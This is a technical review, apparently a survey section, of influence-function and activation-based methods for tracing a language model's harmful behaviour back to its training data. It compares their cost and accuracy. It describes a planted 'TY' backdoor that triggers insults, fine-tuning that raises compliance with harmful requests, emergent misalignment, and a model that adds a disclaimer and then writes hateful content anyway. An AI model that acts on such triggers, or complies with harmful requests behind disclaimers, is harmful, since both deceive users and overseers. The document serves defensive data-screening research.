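Choe and colleagues measured accuracy on models small enough to retrain many times: a three-layer network and a ResNet-9 on images, and GPT-2 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For the LDS, they drew 100 subsets for each task, each containing half the training data, and trained between 5 and 20 models on each subset. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and noticeably better than the other baselines, which included plain inner products of gradients and similarity between activations.

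It also beat TRAK on the two image tasks. The two weren't compared on language modelling because TRAK had no public implementation for it. Each method could use only the final model, so TRAK couldn't average over several models as it normally does. That is a fair test for a developer with one large model, but it doesn't show how TRAK performs at its best.

They also ran a test closer to data screening. They removed the training examples that each method ranked highest for a test image, retrained the model, and checked whether it misclassified the image. For GPT-2, they measured how much worse the retrained model predicted the test text. LoGra again came close to EK-FAC. The test supports removing the top-ranked examples, at least for small models and queries of this kind.

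These accuracy results come from a larger projection than the one in the speed test. The small models used 128 × 128 numbers per weight matrix, while the 8-billion-parameter run used 64 × 64 to save terabytes of storage. These experiments don't show how much the smaller projection reduces accuracy.

Theory gives limited assurance that projection preserves influence scores. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers distances between gradients, but an influence score also multiplies by the inverse curvature, which can magnify errors. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) derives conditions under which projections, including those like LoGra's, preserve influence, and shows that damping changes how many dimensions are needed. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found that the correlation with true influence dropped quickly as the projection shrank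 from 75% to 25% of the original dimension. LoGra keeps a much smaller fraction, one number for every 16,384 weights in the example layer. It may not suffer the same loss, because gradients of large models may have far fewer important directions than entries, but only a retraining test at scale could settle this.

For the large models, Choe and colleagues could only read the top-ranked examples and judge whether they looked relevant. Unadjusted influence scores often favoured outliers with very large gradients, so they normalised each score by the example's influence on itself. The top-ranked examples for Llama 3 mostly shared a subject or style with the query. Those for the smaller Pythia-1.4B were less relevant. When its reply about American healthcare ended in a garbled web address, two of the top three examples were long strings of image links. For a question about household robots, the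 top example was a news report about a plea deal.

Choe and colleagues suggest that incoherent replies give uninformative gradients, that the billion-token sample may have lacked relevant text, or that gradients reflect features people can't recognise. A developer can reduce the first problem by choosing clear examples of the bad behaviour as queries. If the top-ranked documents are still link lists and unrelated news, removing them will discard data without fixing the model.

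### Storage as the limit

LoGra's index takes 3.5 terabytes for a billion tokens, or 3.5 kilobytes per token. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the index is several hundred times larger than the text.

The size of the index depends on the number of sequences, because LoGra stores one vector for each, whatever its length. Dividing 3.5 terabytes by 1.94 million sequences gives 1.8 megabytes per sequence, which matches 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of the 224 weight matrices in the model's layers. LoGra's projection takes little compute but produces a much larger index than TRAK, which would need only 16 kilobytes per sequence for a vector of 4,000 numbers covering the whole model.

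Short fine-tuning examples therefore take more storage per token, but the totals stay manageable. The 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 would need about 1.7 terabytes with a model of this size, and 6,000 examples of insecure code would need 11 gigabytes.

Choe and colleagues say they stopped at a billion tokens mainly because of storage, not compute. They write that with a petabyte of storage, more than 100 billion tokens would be "readily feasible using the same compute resource". At 3.5 kilobytes per token, 100 billion tokens would take up 350 terabytes, which would fit. But logging them would take about 5,900 A100-hours, or two months on four A100s, the most they had. The 15 trillion tokens they cite for Llama 3's pretraining would need an index of over 50 petabytes.

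Halving the projection on each side, from 64 to 32, would cut the index to a quarter of its size, but it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost. Raising it from 64 to 128, the size used in the accuracy tests, would quadruple the index to 14 terabytes for the same billion tokens. Later methods compress the stored gradients further. A developer screening for one known behaviour can skip the index and keep only the scores, which would take about eight megabytes for these 1.94 million sequences.

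## TrackStar and LoRIF: gradient indexes at 160 billion tokens and at 70 billion parameters

The LoGra experiment covered a billion tokens, but the model it examined had trained on about 15,000 times as many. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided this mismatch by training a model on less data and indexing all of it. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, trained for two epochs on English C4, a public collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They stored a projected gradient for every passage.

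### How TrackStar scores a passage

Chang and colleagues call their method TrackStar. It turns the gradient of any text z into a vector h(z), and the score of a training passage is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's:

h(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V)

score(z, q) = cos(h(z), h(q))

V holds the average squared gradient of each weight, which the optimiser already estimates during training. Dividing by its square root stops a few weights with unusually large gradients from dominating the score. P is a two-sided random projection like LoGra's, but it pools the model's layers into 16 blocks and keeps 4,096 numbers per block, or 65,536 in total.

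R is the curvature, estimated from the projected gradients. The queries were unfinished sentences such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and many of the top passages only resembled this template. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second curvature estimate, computed from the queries. This shrinks the roughly 1,000 components that the queries share most strongly. A developer whose sample replies all have the same format would probably need a similar correction.

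### The bill for 160 billion tokens

By the 6N rule, one gradient pass over C4 takes half as much compute as the model's two epochs of training. The batch size and step count in the appendix allow for up to 392 billion training tokens instead of 320 billion, which would lower the fraction to about 40%. Chang and colleagues don't report their running time, so the figures below are estimates based on the A100 speed and cloud prices assumed earlier.

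| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient pass at 6N | 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 17,100 A100-hours | $68,000 |
| Gradient pass at 4N | 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 11,400 A100-hours | $46,000 |
| Index | 95.7 TB | $2,100 a month |

The second row applies if the developer can skip computing the full gradients, as LoGra does. TrackStar divides every entry of the gradient by a different number before projecting it, which would normally rule this out. But Chang and colleagues used the Adafactor optimiser, which normally stores V for each weight matrix as one factor per row and one per column. A developer could apply those factors to the activations and output gradients before projecting them. Adam, a more common optimiser, stores a separate value for every weight, so this shortcut doesn't work for models trained with it.

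TrackStar's index stores 65,536 four-byte numbers for each of 365 million passages. Chang and colleagues give its size as 87 terabytes, which matches if they count in binary terabytes of 2⁴⁰ bytes. Each passage takes up 262 kilobytes, a seventh of what LoGra stores per sequence, because TrackStar pools layers instead of projecting each weight matrix separately.

Storage still limited accuracy. Results for the models with 154 million and one billion parameters had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions. Those for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving, but Chang and colleagues couldn't store a larger index.

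At these prices, storing the index for 32 months costs as much as repeating the gradient pass. The index is therefore worth keeping if new queries are likely within that time and the developer is still using the same model, since an index built from one set of weights doesn't describe a retrained model.

### What the index found

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts. They compared it with two methods that don't need gradients from the model under study. BM25 is a refined form of the TF-IDF word matching described earlier, and Gecko is a model that turns text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings lie close together.

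One measure was whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact, according to a separate model that checked each passage. The other, called the tail-patch score, was how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the finished model took one more training step on a retrieved passage, averaged over the top ten passages.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
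|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Inner product of gradients | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Cosine of gradients | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar found the passages that influenced the model most, while BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact had a lower tail-patch score (0.52%) than those TrackStar retrieved (0.90%). So a developer who removes only the text that openly states something may leave in much of the text that pushes the model towards it.

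The tail-patch score favours gradient methods. A training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient, so the change in the answer's probability is approximately an inner product of gradients, which is close to what TrackStar computes. The test also adds a passage at the end of training, whereas screening involves removing passages and retraining. It wasn't feasible for Chang and colleagues to retrain the model without the passages they found.

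Almost all of the improvement over the plain inner product comes from dividing each vector by its length, which takes almost no compute. Without this step, long and irrelevant passages filled the top ranks because their gradients are large.

Results from small candidate sets were a poor guide to performance at this scale. Chang and colleagues reproduced TRAK's good results when each query had only 300 distractors, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, so 1 is perfect). TRAK's score fell to 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences. The researchers attribute the drop mostly to TRAK's lack of length normalisation and to its correcting for confident answers per example instead of per token.

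In the test most like a safety screen, Chang and colleagues searched for the sources of 1,592 wrong answers from the model. Only 7.1% of the retrieved passages stated the answer the model had given. Many of those answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the dataset expected "comedian". Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from loose associations. A developer could not fix such errors by deleting a small set of false statements.

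### Storing each gradient as two short vectors

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduce the size of the index and of the curvature matrix. They start from LoGra's projected gradient, which for each weight matrix is a small matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns. They approximate this matrix by the product of two thin ones:

projected gradient ≈ u · vᵀ

Here u has d₁ rows, v has d₂ rows, and both have c columns. Storage per gradient falls from d₁ × d₂ numbers to c × (d₁ + d₂). In the large experiments c is 1, so each gradient becomes two vectors. Grosse and colleagues used a similar approximation for query gradients, but with rank 32. Li and colleagues apply it to the training gradients, which take up nearly all the storage.

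Their second saving concerns the curvature. Let G be the matrix with one projected training gradient per row and D columns. Computing influence requires the inverse of GᵀG + λI, which has D rows and D columns. Li and colleagues use a truncated singular value decomposition to find the r directions in which the training gradients are largest, and ignore the curvature in all the others. An identity from linear algebra, the Woodbury identity, then gives the inverse directly:

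(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ) · [I − Q · diag(σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)) · Qᵀ]

The columns of Q are the r directions, and σᵢ² is the total squared size of the training gradients along direction i. For the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, D reaches 176,128 in the most accurate setting. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the full inverse would take 124 gigabytes per layer, while Q with r = 256 takes 180 megabytes.

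For OLMo-3-7B, the two-vector approximation keeps only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients. But the space it saves allows a much larger projection, and Li and colleagues found that enlarging the projection improves accuracy more than adding columns to u and v.

Their results on GPT-2 show this trade-off. LoGra reached an LDS of 0.214 with an index of 144 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). With the same projection, LoRIF's index took only 4.1 gibibytes, but its LDS fell to 0.139. A projection with 16 times as many dimensions raised LoRIF's LDS to 0.207, with an index of only 16.6 gibibytes. EK-FAC had the highest LDS, 0.394, but took 20 hours to score 487 queries. LoRIF's most accurate setting reached 0.343 and took under five minutes, after six hours of preparation.

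Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing single examples. They chose 50 examples from a set of 1,024, retrained GPT-2 without each one, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGra. Both methods are useful for ranking examples but can easily misjudge individual ones.

### What "frontier scale" covers

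The large experiments used OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues indexed 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo and 3.8 million for Apertus, then scored 1,000 queries. They used one H200 GPU for OLMo and two to compute gradients for Apertus.

| Model and method | Preparation | Index | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
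| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.546% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small index | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.495% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large index | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.177% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small index | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.262% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large index | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.391% |

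Li and colleagues changed the tail-patch test to take one training step on all the top examples together, and they used different settings for each model. Their scores therefore can't be compared between the two models or with TrackStar's.

LoRIF claims up to 20 times less storage and up to 20 times faster queries than LoGra. The second and first rows support these figures, but the speed-up excludes preparation time. For the first 1,000 queries on OLMo, the total time including preparation falls by less than 1%, because both methods spend about 68 hours computing gradients. The large OLMo index takes four hours longer to prepare than LoGra's, so it saves time overall only after 46 batches of 1,000 queries. The large Apertus index does so only after 295 batches.

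For a screen of one behaviour, the main benefit is accuracy. On OLMo, preparation takes about 6% longer, but the tail-patch score is 1.8 times as high and the index is less than half the size.

The preparation times agree fairly well with the FLOP count. Li and colleagues cut each Apertus example to 512 tokens, which gives at most 1.95 billion tokens. At 4N FLOP per token and 40% of an H200's rated peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second, computing the gradients should take about 380 GPU-hours, and it took 360. For OLMo, the same calculation gives 44 GPU-hours, but the run took 68, so it used its GPU less efficiently.

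In the January 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues say LoRIF makes gradient-based attribution "practical at frontier scale". The phrase fits the number of parameters better than the amount of data, since even the OLMo set has at most 2.3 billion tokens after cutting, about a seventieth of C4. In a later version, they limit the claim to indexes that serve many queries, and acknowledge that the large runs covered only fine-tuning data and that the gradient pass can still take a lot of compute.

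Truncating the examples also means the screen can miss harmful text. OLMo's fine-tuning examples contain long reasoning before each answer, and Li and colleagues kept only the first 1,024 tokens. If the harmful part of an example comes after that, its gradient never enters the index.

LoRIF's small OLMo index takes about 39 kilobytes per example, so indexing C4's 365 million passages at that setting would take about 14 terabytes. The large setting would take 115 terabytes, more than TrackStar needs, because LoRIF stores separate vectors for every weight matrix. The gradient pass would take about 4,800 H200-hours in either case at the speed of the OLMo run, since compression reduces storage but hardly changes the computation needed to build the index.

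### What the top results look like

Li and colleagues had a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the top-ranked training example for 1,000 queries per model. On OLMo, it rated 17.8% of LoRIF's top results completely irrelevant, compared with 31.7% of LoGra's. For one question about group theory, LoGra's top result was a refusal to reveal Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF returned another problem about matrices.

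Ranking examples by how similar their last-layer activations were to the query's took only 17 gibibytes and seven seconds. The judge rated the results as more relevant than LoGra's, but their tail-patch score was only 0.144%, about a quarter of LoGra's. As with BM25 on C4, the text that looked more related to the query had less effect on the model.

Li and colleagues looked for OLMo examples that both gradient methods ranked first for many queries but that activation similarity missed. One was a request for a hateful monologue, presented as fiction set a thousand years in the future. The assistant's answer noted the safety concerns, added a disclaimer and then wrote the monologue. The example ranked first for different sensitive requests, including one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and comply anyway,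 but they didn't remove the example and retrain to check. A judge model run on the whole dataset would probably have flagged the example too, since the harmful content is explicit.

### A test with the answer known in advance

None of these experiments shows whether a behaviour really came from the text that influence scores point to. In *Under the Influence*, the researchers controlled this by removing a property from the training data. They worked with GPT-2-sized models and followed three steps:

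1. Split the corpus into text that has the property and text that doesn't.
2. Train one model on everything and another only on the text without the property, then keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score a sample of training sentences for those queries and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The properties were four points of English grammar and a set of facts. For grammar, each query was a pair, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one.

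The share of the top ten that had the property varied widely by property. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", where "There are all cars" would be wrong. It reached 51% for two other points of grammar and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where BM25 scored 100%. For facts, it reached 35% with a general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. This version of TrackStar left out the division by √V. Plain gradient similarity, which needs no curvature fit, was weakest throughout. These results support spending compute on the fit, at least on pretraining data, although the researchers used only one training seed for each model.

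They also compared ways of running K-FAC and found that rankings from Grosse and colleagues' rank-32 compression of the query gradients correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from projected gradients. The share of relevant sentences in the compressed version's top ten was at most six percentage points below the best version's, but this small check used only 16 query pairs per point of grammar. These results are a reason to test rank-32 compression on a new model before relying on it.

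Subtracting the incorrect version mattered for reflexives and for words that need a negative, such as "anymore", but for the other properties the correct version alone gave similar rankings. A developer can't know beforehand whether subtraction will matter for a harmful behaviour, which is another reason to subtract a harmless counterpart from the query.

Many of the sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, overlapping with the other two groups. The researchers attribute these fragments to length normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. TrackStar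 uses the same step to keep long irrelevant passages out of its results, so it can also let in short irrelevant ones.

Removing the relevant text affected the model's knowledge of facts much less than its grammar. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts the corpus supported fell from 18.8% to 15.1% in the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from sentences the filter missed or from guessing, since the test was multiple choice. But if a harmful behaviour is spread through the data in the same way, screening out every explicit example may not remove it.

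## Persona vectors and Concept Influence: activations against gradients on fine-tuning data

A developer who already knows which trait to look for, such as malice or flattery, can screen data with activations and doesn't need a gradient index. Chen and colleagues (2025) call the direction in a model's activations that represents the trait a persona vector. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Persona vectors* (2025), they tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

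### Making a persona vector

The developer supplies only the name of the trait and a short description. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which adapts the method to risk-taking, describes the original procedure:

1. A leading language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The same model writes forty questions and a rubric for a judge.
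2. The model under study answers half of the questions ten times under each system prompt. The other half are for testing the finished vector.
3. A judge model scores the answers, and the developer keeps only those that match their prompt, such as malicious answers to a prompt that asked for malice.
4. The developer averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each group. The persona vector is the average for answers that show the trait minus the average for those that don't.

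Generating ten answers to each of twenty questions under each of ten system prompts produces 2,000 answers, and the judge has to read them all. The risk-taking study needs only 120 answers per model, because each of its twelve fixed questions is answered once under each prompt, and it doesn't use a judge. The resulting vector is probably noisier.

The researchers tested whether a vector controls its trait by adding it to the model's activations while the model was writing. Anthropic reports that the evil vector made the model write about unethical acts and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. This is better evidence of control than a correlation, but it does not yet show whether the vectors are useful for screening data.

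### Scoring examples with the vector

Let v be the persona vector and a(x, y) the average activation over the tokens of answer y to prompt x. The two scores are

plain projection = v · a(x, y)

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y′ is the answer the model gives to the same prompt before fine-tuning. If a prompt asks for a villain's speech, almost any answer will have a high plain projection on the evil vector, and the subtraction corrects for this.

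Both scores are defined for examples with a prompt and an answer. Pretraining text has no such division, so the projection difference has no obvious equivalent there.

Anthropic describes a test of the projection difference on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of about a million real conversations with language models. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on the conversations that scored highest for a trait, those that scored lowest, and a random selection. High-scoring data produced more of the trait than random data, and low-scoring data usually produced less. The pattern held after a language model removed the conversations that openly showed the trait.

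Some of the harmful examples that the vector flagged and the judge missed were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which scored highly for sycophancy. Others were answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination. The judge screened for open displays of the trait, so a rubric that also described confident answers to vague questions might have caught more of these cases.

### A shortcut for the generated answers

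The projection difference is slow to compute on a large dataset because the model must generate its own answer for every conversation. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the average activation over that answer with the activation at the last token of the prompt. The forward pass over the training example already computes that activation, so the shortcut adds almost no computation to the plain projection. There is some reason to expect it to work, since Anthropic reports that a persona vector becomes active before the answer begins and predicts which persona the model will adopt.

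DataShield's direction represents compliance with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues compute it from 100 harmful prompts, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, so the set-up needs no generation either. They then choose the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to separate.

To check the shortcut, they averaged the scores over whole datasets and compared them with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were. The correlation was above 0.9 for all three models, so the shortcut can separate compliant datasets from refusing ones. A developer ranking single examples would also want to know how closely it matches the full projection difference on each one.

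Their retraining tests are more informative. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and removed the fifth with the highest scores. After fine-tuning on the rest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 32.5% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark. It complied with 11% before fine-tuning and 61.75% after fine-tuning without filtering. When the data was filtered with Bi-Anchoring, the gradient method of He and colleagues, the model complied with 52%. But Bi-Anchoring uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, so it is a weak substitute for a full gradient screen.

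Another experiment fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked as most harmful. For Llama-3-8B and Alpaca, the examples DataShield chose raised compliance on DirectHarm4 to 63.75%, compared with 43.75% for those chosen by Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, and 36.75% for a random selection. DataShield, which needs only a forward pass to score an example, had the strongest effect in 16 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

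Filtering out a fixed share of the data didn't always make the rest safe. On Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on the filtered data still complied with 60% of the requests, compared with 79% without filtering.

### From an influence function to a projection

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, combines a persona vector with an influence function. Their derivation also explains why a projection should predict anything about training. It removes one term at a time:

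1. **Use the direction as the query.** The query is no longer the log-probability of a reply but the projection of the model's activations onto v as it processes a test text. The gradient of this projection is Jᵀv, where the Jacobian J gives the rate at which each activation changes with each weight. The score is −(J_testᵀ v)ᵀ · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z). This is Concept Influence.
2. **Drop the curvature.** By the chain rule, the training gradient ∇L(z) equals J_trainᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. With an identity matrix in place of the inverse curvature, the score becomes −vᵀ · (J_test J_trainᵀ) · ∇ₐL(z).
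3. **Drop the Jacobians.** Replacing their product with an identity matrix leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z).
4. **Replace the gradient with a difference.** The vector −∇ₐL is the change in activations that would lower the loss fastest. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the activations on the training answer minus those on the model's own answer. This gives the projection difference.
5. **Drop the model's own answer.** Only the plain projection remains.

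Each step changes how much compute the score takes, and the table gives a theoretical count for each one. The persona vectors for Qwen2.5-7B come from layer 20 of 28, so a forward pass to that layer takes about 1.4N FLOP per token.

| After step | What the score needs | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weight gradients and the curvature | 6N, plus the curvature fit |
| 2 | Weight gradients | 6N |
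| 3 | Activation gradients at layer 20 | 2.6N |
| 4 | Activations for two answers | 1.4N, plus writing and reading the model's own answer |
| 5 | Activations for one answer | 1.4N |

Step 3 probably loses the most information. The product J_test J_trainᵀ measures how far a weight change learned from the training text carries over to the test text. Without this product, the test text no longer affects the score. If wrong answers to maths problems make a model malicious, the training text may not look malicious, and the effect would have to show up in how the weight changes carry over.

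Step 4 is more a plausible substitution than a derivation. The difference between two answers and the gradient of the loss both describe how the model would have to change, but they don't necessarily point in the same direction, so the case for projections depends on experiments.

### The cost of 1,000 examples

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples from a set of misaligned opinions:

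| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 s | 20.4 times |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 8.2 times |
| Influence functions | 1,161 s | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 1.0 |

The abstract describes the projection methods as more than ten times faster. That is true of the plain projection but not of the projection difference, where generating answers takes much of the time. At these speeds, a million examples of similar length would take about 16 hours with the plain projection and 39 hours with the projection difference.

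The gap between gradients and the plain projection is much larger than the difference in operation count explains. The influence functions covered only the weights of the attention layers, roughly a tenth of the model, so the backward pass can skip most weight gradients. The whole computation therefore needs only two to three times as many operations as the plain projection, which leaves a factor of about seven to ten unexplained.

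The small batches and large gradients discussed earlier probably account for much of it. The gradient methods processed one example at a time here. Even for the attention layers alone, one example's gradient has about 800 million entries, or 3.3 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, while a projection reduces an example to a vector of 3,584 numbers. If the software also multiplied every training gradient by the inverse curvature, instead of only the query gradient, then for examples of a few hundred tokens that step would take more arithmetic than computing the gradient.

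These times don't include the curvature fit. Kowal and colleagues fitted EK-FAC on 5,000 examples, which takes two rounds of passes. If each pass took as long as scoring one example, the fit would take about three hours, ten times as long as the scoring. Building a persona vector from 2,000 answers would take about three minutes, plus the judge's time, based on the timing test, where writing and reading 1,000 answers added 85 seconds.

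Gradient methods also need a fine-tuned model, because Kowal and colleagues take their test replies from the model after fine-tuning has made it misbehave. The projection methods use the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without first training on it.

### Representation gradient tracing

Stopping after step 3 would give a score that needs neither weight gradients nor generated answers. Kowal and colleagues didn't test that score, but representation gradient tracing (RepT) uses a similar quantity. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind LoRIF) describes each example by two vectors from a single layer. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer. RepT joins the two vectors, then ranks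 training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and the joined vector for a bad reply from the fine-tuned model.

This method takes one forward and one backward pass per example. The backward pass can stop at the chosen layer, so it is very short when that is the last layer, which usually worked well in the tests.

The table compares RepT with other methods for finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data for Llama 2, giving each method's running time and the share of its 100 top-ranked examples that were harmful. LESS, one of the baselines, compares randomly projected weight gradients after adjusting them for the optimiser.

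| Method | 7B model, LoRA | 70B model, LoRA | 7B model, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 20.1 h, 0.108 | out of memory | out of memory |
| LESS | 0.56 h, 0.851 | 4.76 h, 0.380 | 140 h, 0.283 |
| RepT | 0.37 h, 0.999 | 4.97 h, 0.985 | 0.43 h, 0.998 |

In Li and colleagues' results for the 70-billion-parameter model, LESS was slightly faster than RepT and its stored vectors were half the size. This contradicts their claim that RepT was fastest and used the least memory in every configuration. With LoRA, RepT's main advantage is accuracy. It saves a lot of time only when fine-tuning has changed all the weights.

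The LESS figures also support the explanation for the gap in Kowal and colleagues' timings. Switching from LoRA gradients to gradients for all the weights raises the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes by at most half, from 4N to 6N per token. The running time rose 250-fold, so nearly all of the increase must come from handling and projecting gradients with billions of entries.

The near-perfect accuracy is harder to interpret. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues mixed 250 openly harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones. A judge model could probably have separated them too. In another test, they planted a backdoor, a trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Every poisoned prompt began with the letters "TY" and the answers contained an insult. RepT found almost all of these examples, while the gradient baselines did little better than chance. But the examples shared a conspicuous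 feature, and the activation at the end of the prompt may be enough to detect it. Li and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, so the results show that RepT can find planted text that resembles the query, but are weaker evidence about harm from examples that don't resemble it.

### Emergent misalignment as a test bed

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to test, with little compute, whether a ranking of training examples predicts the effects of training. They can remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain and measure the behaviour again. Each LoRA run on a 7-billion-parameter model is quick because the datasets have only a few thousand examples.

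Kowal and colleagues did this with four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and flawed solutions to the school maths problems in GSM8K. Each dataset was half harmless and half harmful. A judge model then scored the retrained model's answers for a trait from 0 to 100.

Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B the most on all four datasets. Training on only a small top-ranked subset strengthened the trait. The evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code set and around ten times as high after training on a subset chosen by influence.

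The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training data was close in subject to the behaviour, as with opinions and medical advice. On the flawed maths data, the plain projection sometimes failed completely. The projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient methods. This fits the weakness introduced in step 3, because a wrong sum has little in common with a malicious answer.

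The projections did comparatively better on other traits and models. The projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical sets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the vector-based methods, and the plain projection did well.

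Much of the benefit seems to come from using a direction as the query instead of a single reply. Concept Influence took only nine seconds longer than ordinary influence functions for 1,000 examples and ranked harmful data better. Its scores also correlated more closely with the projections than ordinary influence scores did. A single reply contains much that is unrelated to the trait. For a violent reply that also mentioned identity checks and free speech, ordinary influence functions gave higher scores to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave higher scores to data about criminality and conspiracy theories. A developer who already computes gradients can therefore improve the screen with little extra computing time by using a direction as the query.

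Most real datasets contain much less harmful data than these. Kowal and colleagues also tried OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers in which 2–3% of the data is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

The plain projection, which needs the least compute, did best here. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, 67, with an evil score of 0.8. This suggests that gradients are unnecessary when the harmful examples are openly toxic. But it is weak evidence for ranking the methods, because the evil scores differed by less than two points on a 100-point scale.

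### Which bad advice does the damage

In the Kowal experiments, a method could do well simply by separating good examples from bad ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues ruled this out in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) by using datasets in which every answer was bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education, then asked it 44 questions on other topics. A judge scored ten answers to each question. For every filtered dataset, they trained 12 models with different starting points and data orders, which makes small differences easier to trust.

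They compared influence functions with the WildGuard classifier. WildGuard rated all the examples unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked them by how confident it was. The results for career advice were:

| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
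| 20% most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence functions distinguished examples that the classifier treated as nearly equivalent. One of the most influential answers advised a software engineer to prepare for a job running servers by learning only the languages for laying out web pages. One of the least influential gave much milder bad advice, recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

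Removing the worst fifth of the examples lowered the misalignment rate by only five percentage points, because the remaining examples were bad too. When Paulo and colleagues trained on just 5% of the data, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples they chose. A few hundred bad examples can be enough to cause misalignment, so a screen that misses a modest share of the bad examples may achieve little.

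WildGuard almost perfectly separated good from bad advice in a half-and-half mixture, which is closer to an ordinary screening task. Its AUC was 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Filtering with EK-FAC still lowered misalignment slightly more, because the bad examples it removed were more damaging. When the harm is visible in the text, a classifier provides most of the benefit of filtering without gradients or a fine-tuned model.

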